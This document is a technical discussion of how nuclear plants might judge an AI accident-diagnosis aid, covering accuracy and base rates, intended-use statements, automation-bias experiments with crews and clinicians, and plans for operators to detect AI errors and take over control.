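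Nobody sees what would have happened without the AI. A skipped inspection, for example, leaves no record of any crack it would have found. A site with two similar turbines can partly get around this by following the AI's recommendations on one and keeping the old schedule on the other. For the diagnosis aid, engineers can play back the recorded signals from an old reactor trip and see what the aid would have displayed, because, as Adelard points out, an AI component consistently gives the same output for the same input. They need a simulator to learn what the crew would have done with that diagnosis.

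A judgement of success applies to one version of the system in one plant. Adelard says that even reordering the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, so any change to what goes into training is likely to require complete revalidation. An update elsewhere in the plant can also make the old test data inapplicable, even if the model has not changed.

People may change how they use the AI, too. A crew that finds the aid helpful after reactor trips may start to consult it during refuelling, for which nobody has tested it. The three regulators ask how to confirm after deployment that an AI model's decisions are consistent with the intended safety priorities, but they do not answer the question.

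### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Vendors often summarise performance in one number, such as 99% accuracy, which can be mistaken for an objective. Suppose one in 1,000 plant disturbances (events such as a pump stopping) is a tube rupture. Suppose also that the diagnosis aid has 99% sensitivity, so it names a rupture in 99% of the disturbances where there is one, and 99% specificity, so it does not name a rupture in 99% of the disturbances where there is none. The table uses these illustrative figures to show what to expect in 100,000 disturbances.

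| | Tube rupture | No tube rupture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid names a rupture | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Aid does not name a rupture | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The aid reports a rupture 1,098 times, and 99 of those reports (about 9%) are correct. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of cases in which the event is present, the share of alarms that are true is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). Here that is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 0.09. A display that never reported a rupture would be correct in 99.9% of cases, so it would have higher overall accuracy than the aid.

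Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Developers may deliberately include extra accidents in the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Adelard considers this appropriate in some cases, such as a system that monitors for leaks. But if the test data also contains extra accidents, so that half the cases are tube ruptures, the same aid has a precision of 99%. The vendor could truthfully report that figure to a plant where only 9% of the alarms will be true.

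Precision also depends on when the crew uses the aid. Suppose operators consult it only after a reactor trip with high radiation in a steam line, and that one such case in five is a tube rupture (again illustrative). With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 96% of the alarms are then true. An objective therefore has to include the conditions of use as well as the performance. It also has to define what counts as a case, because the aid makes a comparison every second. If each comparison counted, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 864 false alarms a day, though probably in clusters.

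Adelard finds little evidence of how confidence values, such as the percentage on the aid's screen, relate to the probability that an output is correct, and says that nobody should rely on them during operation. A rule such as "follow the aid when it shows more than 90%" would therefore be unsafe.

### An intended-use statement

The regulators suggest what an intended-use description might cover, but their list doesn't include how well the AI must perform or who decides whether it has done so. A plant can add both. A statement for the diagnosis aid might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

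- Purpose: the aid gives the crew a second diagnosis, so that crews enter the correct emergency procedure more often than they would without it, and no later.
- Limits of use: the crew may use the aid with the reactor at power and for four hours after a trip, but not during refuelling. It covers the 25 listed events only. If more than ten of its 300 signals are missing, the crew ignores it.
- Measures: engineers record how often the aid names each listed event within two minutes, and how often it names a listed event when none has occurred. On the simulator, instructors record which procedure crews choose, and how quickly, with a correct diagnosis on the screen, with a wrong one and with the aid off.
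- Thresholds: the aid names at least 95% of tube ruptures and at least 90% of every other listed event. It names a listed event in no more than one in 1,000 disturbances that are not on the list. When the aid is wrong, crews choose the correct procedure at least as often as crews without it.
- What the aid must never do: it never operates equipment, silences an alarm or covers another display. It never shows a diagnosis that is more than five seconds old.
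- Who judges, and when: a senior operator, a simulator instructor and an engineer from outside the project review the results before installation, after every reactor trip, once a year and before anyone installs a retrained version. The vendor supplies data but has no vote. If the aid misses a threshold, the operations manager switches it off until the reviewers have found out why.

The objective compares crews with and without the aid because crews already diagnose most accidents correctly without it. An aid that is right 95% of the time would be a poor adviser to a crew that is right 98% of the time, unless the two tend to make different mistakes. Because of the timing condition, the plant cannot claim success if crews choose better procedures but take too long to choose them.

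The thresholds follow Adelard's advice that requirements should specify the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, which may differ by type of error. Each event needs its own minimum because a high average can hide an event that the aid almost always misses. Showing that the aid meets the thresholds for rarer errors may take many tests.

Developers often split one data set into training and test parts. Adelard warns that such a test will not reveal a systematic deficiency that both parts share. For example, if a simulator models steam-line radiation incorrectly, an aid trained on it will pass a test on the same simulator. The engineers should therefore include recordings of real trips in the test and, if possible, cases from a different simulation program.

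The statement's entry on what the aid must never do contains only prohibitions that ordinary engineering can enforce. For example, the aid cannot open a valve if it has no connection to the valve, and a simple timer can blank the screen when the diagnosis is too old. A requirement that the aid never give a wrong diagnosis would be useless because, according to Adelard, an AI component will not be accurate on every input and so will fail any requirement written in absolute terms.

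### Advice, action and outcome

After a real event, reviewers have to decide whether the aid did what the plant intended. It helps to assess separately whether the advice was right, whether the crew followed it and how the event ended. If a steam generator tube bursts, a good outcome might be that the crew stops the leak before the generator overfills.

| Advice | Crew's response | Outcome | Was the intent met? |
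|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Good | Yes, if the crew would otherwise have chosen wrongly or taken longer |
| Right | Followed | Bad | Yes for the diagnosis, on the same condition; something else went wrong, such as a pump failure |
| Right | Not followed | Good | No; the crew managed without the aid |
| Right | Not followed | Bad | No; the model was accurate but did not help the crew |
| Wrong | Followed | Good | No; luck or other equipment prevented harm |
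| Wrong | Followed | Bad | No; the aid misled the crew |
| Wrong | Not followed | Good | No, although the crew's check worked |
| Wrong | Not followed | Bad | No; the crew may also have lost time on the wrong advice |

Only the first two rows can show that the aid met its purpose, and one of them has a bad outcome. If the plant counted good outcomes instead, it would credit the aid with four rows, including two in which its advice was wrong. If it counted accurate diagnoses, it would include the two rows in which the crew did not use the diagnosis. The table cannot show who is to blame for a bad outcome.

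The row in which a crew follows wrong advice and nothing bad happens deserves the most attention because it is the easiest to ignore. A similar case, without AI, occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because they relied on the rising pressurizer level. The reactor was at only 9% power, the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but the President's Commission found that neither told other plants what operators should have done. Eighteen months later, the crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at much higher power.

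To fill in the table accurately, the reviewers need to know what the crew thought before it saw the aid's diagnosis. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the crew followed the aid or had already reached the same conclusion. The concept of operations already requires the crew to make its own diagnosis first, so one operator only has to record that diagnosis and the time.

The same record can be used on the simulator to measure the aid's net effect on diagnoses. Suppose crews make 200 diagnoses and get 180 right without the aid. After seeing its output, they correct 12 of the 20 wrong diagnoses but change five of the 180 right ones to wrong. The total rises to 187, a net gain of seven. A more accurate model could produce a smaller gain if crews were more likely to accept its errors.

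### Do conventional systems have the same problem?

A supporter of the diagnosis aid could reply that plants have never judged conventional equipment this strictly. A reactor protection system also operates for years without a serious accident. When one happens, other equipment and the crew affect the result, and nobody sees what would have happened without the system. The valve light at Three Mile Island was also a conventional device, and its objective was badly chosen. The supporter would be right on these points, and a plant that demanded proof from real accidents would have to reject much of its existing equipment.

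It is less convincing when applied to the specification. Engineers can feed a conventional protection system false signals just above and just below its pressure limit and see whether it responds correctly. If it does, they can reasonably expect it to do so at the pressures in between, because they know how the circuit or program works. The specification could still be wrong, as it was for the valve light, but people can read it and find the error.

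The diagnosis aid has no equivalent. Adelard explains that the training data effectively become an AI component's specification, and that they may not match the requirements as the designers understand them. If engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the system without AI. Testing the edges of the specification is also less useful, since AI models can fail far from any boundary where an engineer would expect trouble. An aid that recognises a large leak and a small one may still miss a medium one.

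A human operator may be a fairer comparison. Nobody can completely specify how a senior operator diagnoses an accident, yet plants rely on that diagnosis. But the three regulators note that specialists have established human capabilities and vulnerabilities over decades, and that existing rules cover how plants train, certify and monitor workers. If an operator confuses two accidents on the simulator, an instructor can ask why and has a reasonable idea of what else that person might get wrong. If the diagnosis aid made the same mistake, the instructor would know only that it had failed on that set of signals.

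## What experiments show about crews and faulty automation

Nobody can list in advance the signals on which the diagnosis aid will fail, but since the 1970s researchers have run experiments that record what people do when a machine they work with fails. Many of the participants were students, and many of the machines followed fixed rules, so a plant has to judge whether each result would hold for a licensed crew working with a learned component.

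### Too much reliance, or too little

According to *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear safety reviews, automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the diagnosis aid reports nothing during a tube rupture, the crew may decide that a radiation monitor is faulty. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. The aid might report a leak inside the reactor building, and the crew might start the procedure for that leak even though the steam-line monitors show high radiation.

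Complacency is a decline in checking after a machine has worked well for some time. An operator who has compared the aid with the instruments 200 times (an illustrative figure) and never found an error has learned to see the check as wasted effort, so the decline isn't simply laziness. Stein points out that an aid with 95% accuracy may therefore do the most harm after its users have stopped checking. People may also search less widely for causes once a screen has shown one.

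Automation can also weaken situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing now and where it is heading. An operator who reads a diagnosis from a screen can skip the pressure, level and radiation readings needed to work it out, and then has to catch up quickly if the screen is wrong. Early experiments on noticing failures, reviewed by the US research organisation MITRE, gave mixed results. Some flight simulations seemed to favour automatic control, but Kessel and Wickens at the University of Illinois consistently found over five years that people were slower to notice a failure when a machine had control. One likely reason is that people who steer a system themselves feel how it responds.

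Skill decay takes longer, as people who no longer diagnose accidents themselves get worse at it and may not notice until they have to diagnose one. Stein cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the crew did not make the required manual recovery. He warns against explaining the accident by automation bias alone. The accident can't prove skill decay either, since the crew was also confused about what the aircraft was doing. An experiment that lasts an afternoon or a week can't measure a loss that builds up over years, so the case for skill decay among reactor operators depends more on general knowledge about unused skills than on the simulator studies described below.

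The opposite error is to reject good advice. In the earlier example, only 9% of the diagnosis aid's tube rupture reports were true. An operator who dismissed every report would be right 91% of the time, but would also dismiss every real rupture the aid found. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) includes unreliable automation that operators stop using in its list of breakdowns. Telling operators to distrust the aid therefore does not solve the problem. They need to trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is difficult if the screen looks the same in both cases.

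### Licensed crews at Halden

Some of the most realistic evidence comes from the Halden project in Norway, an international programme that tests licensed crews on a full-scope simulator. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists automation experiments there from 1997 onwards.

One Halden experiment bears on whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. The degree rises as a machine takes over more of a task and moves from gathering information towards acting on it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the findings. With more automation, people did routine work better and with less effort, but they were less aware of the situation and did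 worse when the automation failed. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. If it holds in control rooms, the controller version of the diagnosis aid should do better than the adviser on an ordinary tube rupture but leave the crew in more trouble when the diagnosis is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed nuclear crews. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three versions of a computerised procedure system that did progressively more of the work. Each crew faced a different variant of the same scenario at each degree of automation. The scenario began with a pressure relief system test of about 30 minutes that opened and closed 16 pilot valves, the small valves that operate the large relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its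 relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew's best response was to close a block valve.

A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, and then an automatic reactor trip. Both events activated the relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve twice more while other problems accumulated. The solution was not obvious even to professionals. Some crews found the block valve, some tried less effective approaches and some never solved the problem.

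Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the lumberjack effect, which would have meant that crews with more automation handled the stuck valve worse. They did not find the expected change in workload either. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the reverse of the prediction. The effect was large, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores once differences between crews were set aside.

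### Do the Halden results contradict the meta-analysis?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the Halden experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their most serious objection is that the effect concerns an aid that breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas at Halden a valve in the plant broke and the procedure system did not mislead anyone. More help from a working aid might well make a crew better at handling a broken valve. The objection is slightly overstated, because the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, and to an operator a procedure that will not continue is a kind of automation failure. But a stopped procedure is easier to notice than a confident wrong diagnosis, so the experiment provides little evidence about the failure that matters most for the diagnosis aid.

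The awareness measure is also open to doubt. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to know the position. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the stuck valve recurred throughout the scenario, so the operators were rating something they had been working on rather than recalling an isolated event. This makes the ratings more credible as a measure of understanding, but they don't show whether an operator knew the current readings.

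The dispute over sample size is more evenly balanced. Wickens and colleagues asked how likely an experiment with eight crews was to miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which they calculated gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They could still have missed a small effect.

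Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the benefit side of the trade-off. Operators reported more difficulty staying "in the loop" as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. These ratings may partly reflect unfamiliar software, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out, but a complaint about losing track of a procedure is useful to a designer even if response times have not changed.

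The Halden results contradict the meta-analysis only on situation awareness, and only if the importance ratings measure it properly. On performance after a failure, they are a reason not to assume that a laboratory finding applies to licensed crews, but they do not refute the finding, because the procedure system never gave wrong advice. The system also followed fixed rules, so the experiment does not show that a crew would catch a wrong diagnosis from a neural network. A plant could still cite it as evidence that automating procedure steps need not leave a crew less able to handle broken equipment.

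### Why students and crews may differ

The participants are one likely reason for the difference. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students. The students typically learned a simplified task in a few hours and did several things at once. A licensed crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who check each step, any of which could hide or remove an effect that appears when one student works alone.

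The four experiments with non-students show no consistent effect. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect on any of six measures. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, airline pilots in a full-scope cockpit simulator did better at routine work with more automation. Calhoun and colleagues found that military personnel did worse at routine work with more automation, though the task lay outside their specialty. Cummings and Mitchell also tested military personnel and found no effect on routine work or awareness.

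These null results are not yet good evidence that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect. The scoring method ranks the degrees of automation by whether the differences between them are statistically significant, so a difference that falls short of significance counts as zero. Experiments with professionals are expensive and therefore often small, so they tend to score zero even when there is a moderate effect.

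Experiments with students and with licensed crews may both underestimate how often a real crew would miss an error by the diagnosis aid. This shared limitation may matter more than the differences between the two groups. Most experiments include several failures in one session, and people who miss the first often catch the later ones. The Halden crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario. At a plant, the aid might be right for years before its first serious error, which gives the crew much more time to become complacent.

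The NRC has used data from licensed operators, collected at Halden and in training scenarios, and from published experiments with novices outside the nuclear field. It considers each source to have strengths and weaknesses. Its own test programme collects data from both novices and operators on nuclear tasks, which helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the participants' experience.

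Newer work at Halden addresses part of the gap. Skraaning's presentation describes experiments on what he calls systemic automation failures, in which the automation may be working as designed. For example, it may continue to pursue its goal without detecting that a component has broken, or compensate for the fault so well that the operator cannot see it. The researchers are studying how such failures affect the performance of single operators on a simulator of a small modular reactor, and what could help. A learned diagnosis aid could fail in the same way if it received data from a faulty sensor. But an operator tested alone has no colleague to notice the problem, so applying these results to a full crew will require care.

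### AI support in simulated control rooms

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected faults and recommended a procedure with specific values, and another group worked without it. The researchers collected data from questionnaires, eye tracking, smartwatches and simulator records, and reported encouraging results for decision-making, perceived workload and situation awareness in the scenarios they used.

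Their system is a mixture of engineered and learned parts. Experts built a model of how faults affect the process, and a second component learned control actions by trial and error. The expert model gives each possible fault h a probability based on the evidence e, and each action a a value U(a, h) for how well it would work if h were the true fault. It then recommends the action with the highest expected value:

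EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

As an illustration, suppose a falling pressure reading has a 70% chance of coming from a leak and a 30% chance of coming from a faulty sensor. Closing a valve gains 10 points if there is a leak but loses 20 if the sensor is faulty, so its expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. Checking another sensor first gains 4 points in either case, so the system recommends that check. An engineer can inspect these numbers, which is an advantage over a neural network. But like the diagnosis aid, the system can give a definite recommendation even when the true fault is missing from its list.

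Abbas and colleagues also summarise a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, whose backgrounds resembled those of new plant operators. After training and passing a qualification test, the students used a support system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, which is close to what the diagnosis aid does. With the system, errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. The students reported less mental workload and preferred having the system.

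These gains show that support can help inexperienced people find a procedure, but they probably overstate the benefit for senior operators, who make fewer errors to begin with. Abbas and colleagues do not report whether the 32 students ever received wrong advice, or whether the system had learned from data. The result is therefore about the benefit of an aid that works, as is most of what they report about their own 47 participants. In another project they describe, a rule-based system for the early stage of a nuclear emergency cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. The remaining 5% would include noticing when the system had applied the wrong rule.

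### When the advice is wrong

Medical researchers have tested the effects of wrong advice more directly. Stein describes a randomised study in 13 US states in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while AI with a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, trainee doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with help from a computer system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. The doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

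Good advice can also help a great deal. In a trial on chest pain that Stein cites, support from the language model GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But an average over all cases can hide those in which advice led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. Stein reports that clinicians did this after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases across controlled studies. In the earlier simulator example, crews who saw the aid's output corrected 12 of their 200 diagnoses and changed five from right to wrong. At the medical rates, they would change 12 to 22 from right to wrong, which would cancel the benefit or turn it into a loss.

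The randomised study and the GPT-4 trial concerned learned AI, so they are closer to the diagnosis aid than the Halden experiments are, but their setting is much further from a reactor control room. A doctor reading a written case works alone and gets no new readings, whereas a reactor crew can watch whether the pressure responds as the diagnosis predicts. Reactor crews probably share the tendency to follow wrong advice, but the percentages from these two studies do not apply to them.

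Experienced people are less likely to follow faulty automation, but they still sometimes do. In realistic cockpit simulations, according to Stein, pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted other evidence and their own earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. These systems were cockpit alerts, not machine-learning diagnostic tools, but the finding suggests that plant operators' assurances that they would never follow an aid blindly are poor evidence of what they will do.

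Adding a second person does not necessarily help catch problems that the automation fails to flag. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded to such problems no better than individuals did, possibly because each person assumed that somebody else had checked. The result may not transfer fully to control room crews, which have more formal roles than most teams, including a senior operator who directs the others. But a plant should not count four people looking at the same screen as four independent checks. In related experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while following the required procedure did not protect them in the same way.

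These errors also occur outside experiments. During the Iraq war in 2003, operators of Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified the aircraft, and three people died. A later analysis cited by Stein identified unwarranted trust in the classification as a main factor, and traced it to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. Patriot crews had very little time to check, unlike reactor crews in most accidents, but they too were trained professionals using a system with a reputation for reliability.

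### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

A natural response is to show operators why the aid reached its conclusion. Engineers call this transparency, but the word has two opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish seeing into automation, so that people can follow what it is doing, from seeing through it, so that they hardly notice it. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX chose the second kind for the flight control software involved in two fatal crashes. The software worked as designed, but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable sensor data.

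Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested see-into transparency at Halden in three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed what controllers, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and protection functions were doing to individual components. The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, where a dedicated display explained the activity of automation that carried out whole procedures.

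All three experiments involved conventional automation. A display can give the complete reason an interlock has blocked a valve, because the rule is short and certain. An explanation of a whole procedure is longer and takes attention away from the plant, which may be why it helped less. The diagnosis aid would be even harder to explain, because a neural network has no short rule to display. The positive results are therefore weak support for adding an explanation panel to the aid, and the third result is a reason to test such a panel before relying on it.

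Experiments on military decision aids have also produced mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a design scheme in which the machine shows its goals, then its reasoning, and finally its predictions with their uncertainty. Trust sometimes rose convincingly, though in one experiment only in particular blocks of data. Task performance sometimes improved as expected, but not always. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The tasks were quite different from running a reactor, and the displays varied so much between experiments that even the positive results are hard to generalise.

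Experiments have to measure trust and accuracy separately because a display can improve one and not the other. Suppose the aid is right in a share r of cases, and the crew reaches the correct diagnosis with probability a when the aid is right and b when it is wrong. The crew's overall accuracy is then ra + (1 − r)b. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the advice is right will raise a and lower b. The table uses illustrative figures for a cautious crew (a = 0.97, b = 0.85) and a trusting one (a = 0.99, b = 0.60).

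| | Aid right in 95% of cases | Aid right in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious crew, overall accuracy | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Trusting crew, overall accuracy | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Cautious crew, when the aid is wrong | 85% | 85% |
| Trusting crew, when the aid is wrong | 60% | 60% |

Greater trust makes each failure of either aid more dangerous. It raises average accuracy with the better aid and lowers it with the worse one. A vendor who reported only that operators trusted the explained version more, or only that average accuracy rose, would leave out the number a safety reviewer most needs. To be useful, an explanation would have to raise b by helping the crew see when a particular diagnosis is wrong.

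Explanations did little to help clinicians who saw biased AI in the 13-state study. Without an explanation, they did 11.3 percentage points worse than they did without AI. With one, they did 9.1 points worse, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Stein concludes that current explanations are not a reliable safeguard against automation bias. The study tested learned AI, so it bears on the diagnosis aid more directly than the experiments on interlocks do, although a reactor crew could compare an explanation with live instruments.

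Displaying uncertainty could work better in principle, because people can use a low percentage as a cue to check. Its effect on accuracy depends on whether the percentage falls when the aid is more likely to be wrong. If it stays high when the aid is wrong, it can increase trust without helping anyone catch the error. Adelard's doubts about confidence values apply here. The military experiments do not settle whether displaying uncertainty improves accuracy, because Skraaning and colleagues summarise them by outcome and do not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of other information on the display. A plant that wants to show a percentage would have to test its effect with both wrong and right diagnoses.

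### Slow work with documents

Most AI in nuclear plants today searches, sorts or drafts documents, and people use it over days or months. Stein's paper is about a similar case, the review of safety analyses by engineers and regulators. It reports no new experiment and relies on research from medicine, aviation and defence. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from such reviews is limited because large-scale use of AI is only beginning.

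Document reviewers do not face some of the pressures of a control room. They have time to go back to the original calculation, and several people may examine it at different stages. They must give written reasons, which others can challenge. An operator dealing with a burst tube may have only minutes to decide, has other tasks to perform and cannot undo every action. Findings about errors of commission made in a hurry therefore apply less well to reviewers.

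But slow work also carries risks. A reviewer who uses an AI summary every day may gradually stop opening the full safety analysis, which can run to thousands of pages, and may come to treat the absence of AI flags as evidence that nothing is wrong. Reviewers at each stage may assume that someone at another stage checked the AI's output. Requiring a written justification gives little protection if the reviewer copies it from the AI. Staff who no longer do the preliminary analysis may also lose the skill to judge whether the AI did it properly.

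A reviewer who misses a gap in a safety analysis may also see no sign of it for years, whereas a crew that follows a wrong diagnosis can see on its instruments that the leak has not stopped. Stein recommends structured independent checks, links from each AI finding to the underlying evidence, and periodic reviews without AI. These manual reviews could catch errors that the AI had missed and show whether staff can still find such errors themselves.

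## Planning how the crew detects a failure and takes over

A control room crew has far less time than a document reviewer to catch an AI's error, so the plant has to plan how operators will notice a failure and take over. In a handover, control or judgement passes between the AI component and the crew, in either direction. Only judgement passes with the adviser version of the diagnosis aid, but with the controller version the crew also takes over pumps and valves partway through a procedure.

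CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list five things a plant has to work out: how the AI monitors itself, how people monitor it, how anyone recognises the need to step in, how control passes to the crew, and when it may return to the AI. The best answers depend on how many failures conventional equipment can stop before the crew has to step in.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Bounding means that a conventional system limits the AI's inputs and outputs. Suppose an AI component adjusts the water flow to a steam generator (all figures are illustrative). It can request anything from 0 to 100%, but a simple limiter passes on only values between 45% and 55% and changes the flow by at most one percentage point a minute. If the AI suddenly requests 90%, the flow rises gradually to 55% and stays there. If every flow in that range is safe, operators don't have to catch the error within seconds. The limiter also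 works just as well when operators are least alert, around four in the morning.

Limiting an AI's outputs to a safe range is easiest when the outputs are simple. If the AI sets several values at once, engineers have to show that every combination within the limits is safe. Tight limits also reduce the benefit of using AI. Adelard adds that safe limits are not a reason to use the AI, because a random number generator would be equally safe within the same limits.

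A limiter can also hide a failure, because the crew sees a steady 55% flow and does not know that the model's output is 90%. The display should therefore show both the flow set by the model and the actual flow, with an alarm if the limiter overrides the model for more than about a minute.

Under the intended-use statement, the crew must ignore the diagnosis aid when more than ten of its 300 signals are missing. A short conventional program could count the missing signals and blank the screen, so the crew wouldn't have to remember the rule. It is much harder to detect that 300 readings, each normal on its own, form a combination unlike anything in the training data. Researchers are working on detectors for this, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them at present.

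A diagnosis has no upper or lower limit to enforce. A fixed rule could withhold "steam generator tube rupture" whenever all the steam-line radiation monitors read normal, but it would also withhold a correct diagnosis if the monitors had failed. Showing the conflict next to the diagnosis and letting the crew investigate is probably better. Bounding therefore leaves most of the adviser's errors for the crew to catch.

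### How the AI monitors itself

The simplest self-monitor is a timer that raises an alarm when the software stops updating. More advanced monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the model, for instance by checking whether its output stays the same when the inputs change slightly. They run continuously and can react before an operator would. But Adelard notes that such a monitor is usually part of the AI component or depends on its outputs, so the same flaw may affect both. Some failures, such as a wrong but plausible diagnosis, also have no visible symptom.

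An unstable output is easier to spot. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analysed a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. In one failure the recommendation keeps changing, and in another it takes too long to understand. They traced each failure back to possible causes and forward to its effects on people. A controller who repeatedly cannot make sense of the recommendations may start to ignore them or follow them without understanding.

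Hysteresis can reduce instability by making a system wait for a clear change before it switches. For example, the diagnosis aid might display a new event only after it has ranked first for 20 seconds (an illustrative figure). This makes the screen easier to read, but it also delays corrections by 20 seconds and hides the flicker that would have warned operators of the instability. A small on-screen count of suppressed changes would preserve that warning.

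A poor self-monitor is easy to recognise on the simulator because its status light stays green during a wrong diagnosis, and operators cite the light as a reason to believe the diagnosis. Labelling the light "software running" instead of "healthy" would mislead them less. If the monitor is too sensitive, operators silence it without looking.

### How the crew monitors the AI

The crew needs readings that don't pass through the AI. Besides the displays of the plant's safety status, the Part 53 text in the eCFR requires radiation monitoring inside the plant and automatic indication of whether safety systems are operable or bypassed. Together these cover much of what an operator needs to check a diagnosis. But if a panel meter and the AI use the same pressure sensor, a fault in the sensor affects both, so their agreement proves little. A chemist's sample from the steam generator would be more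 independent, though it takes longer.

The plant must also decide when operators should check the aid. Constant comparison finds errors soonest, but it occupies an operator and encourages complacency. Checking only before acting on the advice focuses effort where an error would do harm, but it misses events the aid fails to report. The adviser's concept of operations avoids this gap because the crew makes its own diagnosis first. The controller, however, would need continuous supervision.

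According to Adelard, the most realistic option for nuclear uses is for a person to mediate all or key decisions. For more critical uses, or while a plant is introducing a system, the AI might act only when asked. An instructor can test the monitoring plan by blanking the AI's screen and asking the operators what they would look at instead. If they hesitate, they have probably been using the AI as their main instrument.

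### What triggers intervention

A takeover can begin when the AI signals that it needs help, a conventional monitor raises an alarm, or the crew decides to step in. The AI's signal can include useful details, but it will not come if the model's output is wrong and its confidence is high. A conventional monitor does not depend on the model's confidence, but it only covers problems that engineers can express as a limit. Setting that limit at the edge of the safe range leaves the crew little time to act, while setting it too cautiously makes them take over repeatedly without need.

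When the AI's diagnosis is wrong but plausible, the crew's own doubt may be the only thing that prompts them to take over. Adelard distinguishes detecting a problem, which means suspecting that something is wrong, from detecting an error, which means establishing that it is. Operators must be free to act on a suspicion, even if an investigation later finds no fault, because requiring proof first would leave them investigating software during an accident.

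A written rule makes it easier for the crew to stop relying on the aid. For example, the rule could say that if the crew and the aid still disagree after four minutes (an illustrative figure), the crew sets the aid aside and continues with the instruments alone. A junior operator then doesn't have to argue for overriding a machine with a good record. The crew will sometimes discard correct advice, but this does little harm if they can reach the right diagnosis without the aid. Whether four minutes is short enough depends on how long the plant can wait for the crew to act.

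### Comparing the time available with the time required

NRC reviewers have a method for this comparison, which comes from concern about common-cause failures in digital protection systems. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) covers these failures. If the digital system fails, the plant may rely on operators to do its work by hand. The NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) gives guidance on these actions and is Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, the agency's manual for its reviewers.

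Attachment A to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), Chapter 18 of its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, has replaced that appendix, which was a separate document. The attachment applies to any credited human action, meaning an operator action that the plant's safety analysis relies on. Applicants may use another method if they justify it. The plan's revision list gives this version of the chapter, Revision 3, as the latest.

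Analysts calculate the time available from how the plant behaves, for example how long a damaged steam generator takes to overfill. To find the time required, they divide the crew's response into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and estimate how long each takes. They have to include time for diagnosis, conversation and walking. They can assume no more than the minimum crew, and if the action needs more people, they add the time to call them in. The NRC cautions that the time intervals in one US standard may be inaccurate for this purpose because they were validated on analogue controls.

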